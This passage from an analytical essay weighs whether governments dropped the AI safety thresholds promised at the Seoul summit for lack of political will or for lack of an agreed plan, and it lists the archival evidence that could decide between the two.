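4. China did not join the promise, so any resulting text would have lacked one of the two leading AI powers.
5. Nobody specified how governments would check compliance.
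6. Governments therefore had no agreed plan to abandon, and greater political will would only have brought them back to the drafting stage.

The third premise depends on the public record, which may be incomplete because diplomats often keep drafts private. The Paris draft became public only because somebody leaked it. The fourth premise shows that thresholds would not have been global at first, but a plan among allies could still have covered most of the leading developers in 2024. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not rule out taking part later.

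On the fifth premise, Kraus adds that the world still lacks reliable technology to verify that the major powers are keeping an agreement. But governments could have started by applying a threshold to test results from their own institutes.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that governments did not abandon a finished agreement. They may still have abandoned a serious attempt to reach one, which is often what people mean by a retreat.

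### Whether a missing plan shows missing will

Will and plans may not be separate, as both arguments assume. Writing an international threshold takes months of officials' time and forces a government to settle disputes with its own companies and departments. Ministers are unlikely to do this work for a text they don't expect to use. If so, the lack of a plan is a result of the lack of will, not a rival explanation. The White House accord of 2026 acquired deadlines quickly, which lends this some support.

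If every missing plan proves a lack of will, no evidence could show that a plan was too hard to write. Thresholds may have been too hard to set. Experts disagreed about whether they should be numerical, and even a large laboratory trial two years later could not determine whether AI models had doubled a novice's chance of success. Governments also sometimes write plans they hope never to use, such as plans for evacuating a city.

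It also leaves open whether governments lost the will to cooperate or never had it. Britain's spending on its institute suggests that some were serious in 2023, while France's record suggests that others signed the Bletchley Declaration out of politeness.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Several kinds of record would help, and some may become public as governments release their files or former officials write about the period.

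| Evidence | Would favour lost support | Would favour no agreed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry and institute papers, May 2024 to February 2025 | Draft thresholds, and staff who later received other work | Notes of meetings, with no draft and no assigned author |
| Messages between France and the Seoul signatories | Requests to put thresholds on the programme, which France refused | No requests |
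| Dated drafts of the Paris statement | A government struck out the promise to monitor companies, over objections | The promise disappeared and nobody defended it |
| China's reasons for not signing in Seoul | A dispute over wording that more talks could have settled | Opposition to common thresholds in principle |

The dates on these papers matter as much as their contents. If drafting stopped before 5 November 2024, the American election did not stop it. If it stopped in the last week of January 2025, either Trump's officials or the DeepSeek shock might have been responsible, and only the correspondence could show which. The explanation would also differ depending on whether officials were told to stop or dropped the draft after months of disagreement over the pass mark.

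Events since Paris provide a rougher test of these explanations. In February 2025, Wildeford predicted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that opinion on AI would shift again by 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident might make governments take the risks more seriously. Both were broadly right, yet no government revived the Seoul thresholds after the attack on Hugging Face. Governments may never have had a usable draft, or they may still have been unwilling to limit their own companies.

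The Geneva summit in June 2027 could better distinguish these possibilities. If ministers there give a named official the job of writing thresholds, and a usable text follows within months, the earlier failure will look like the result of a lack of will. If they try seriously and still cannot agree on a test, a pass mark or China's role, the plan itself will look like the bigger obstacle.
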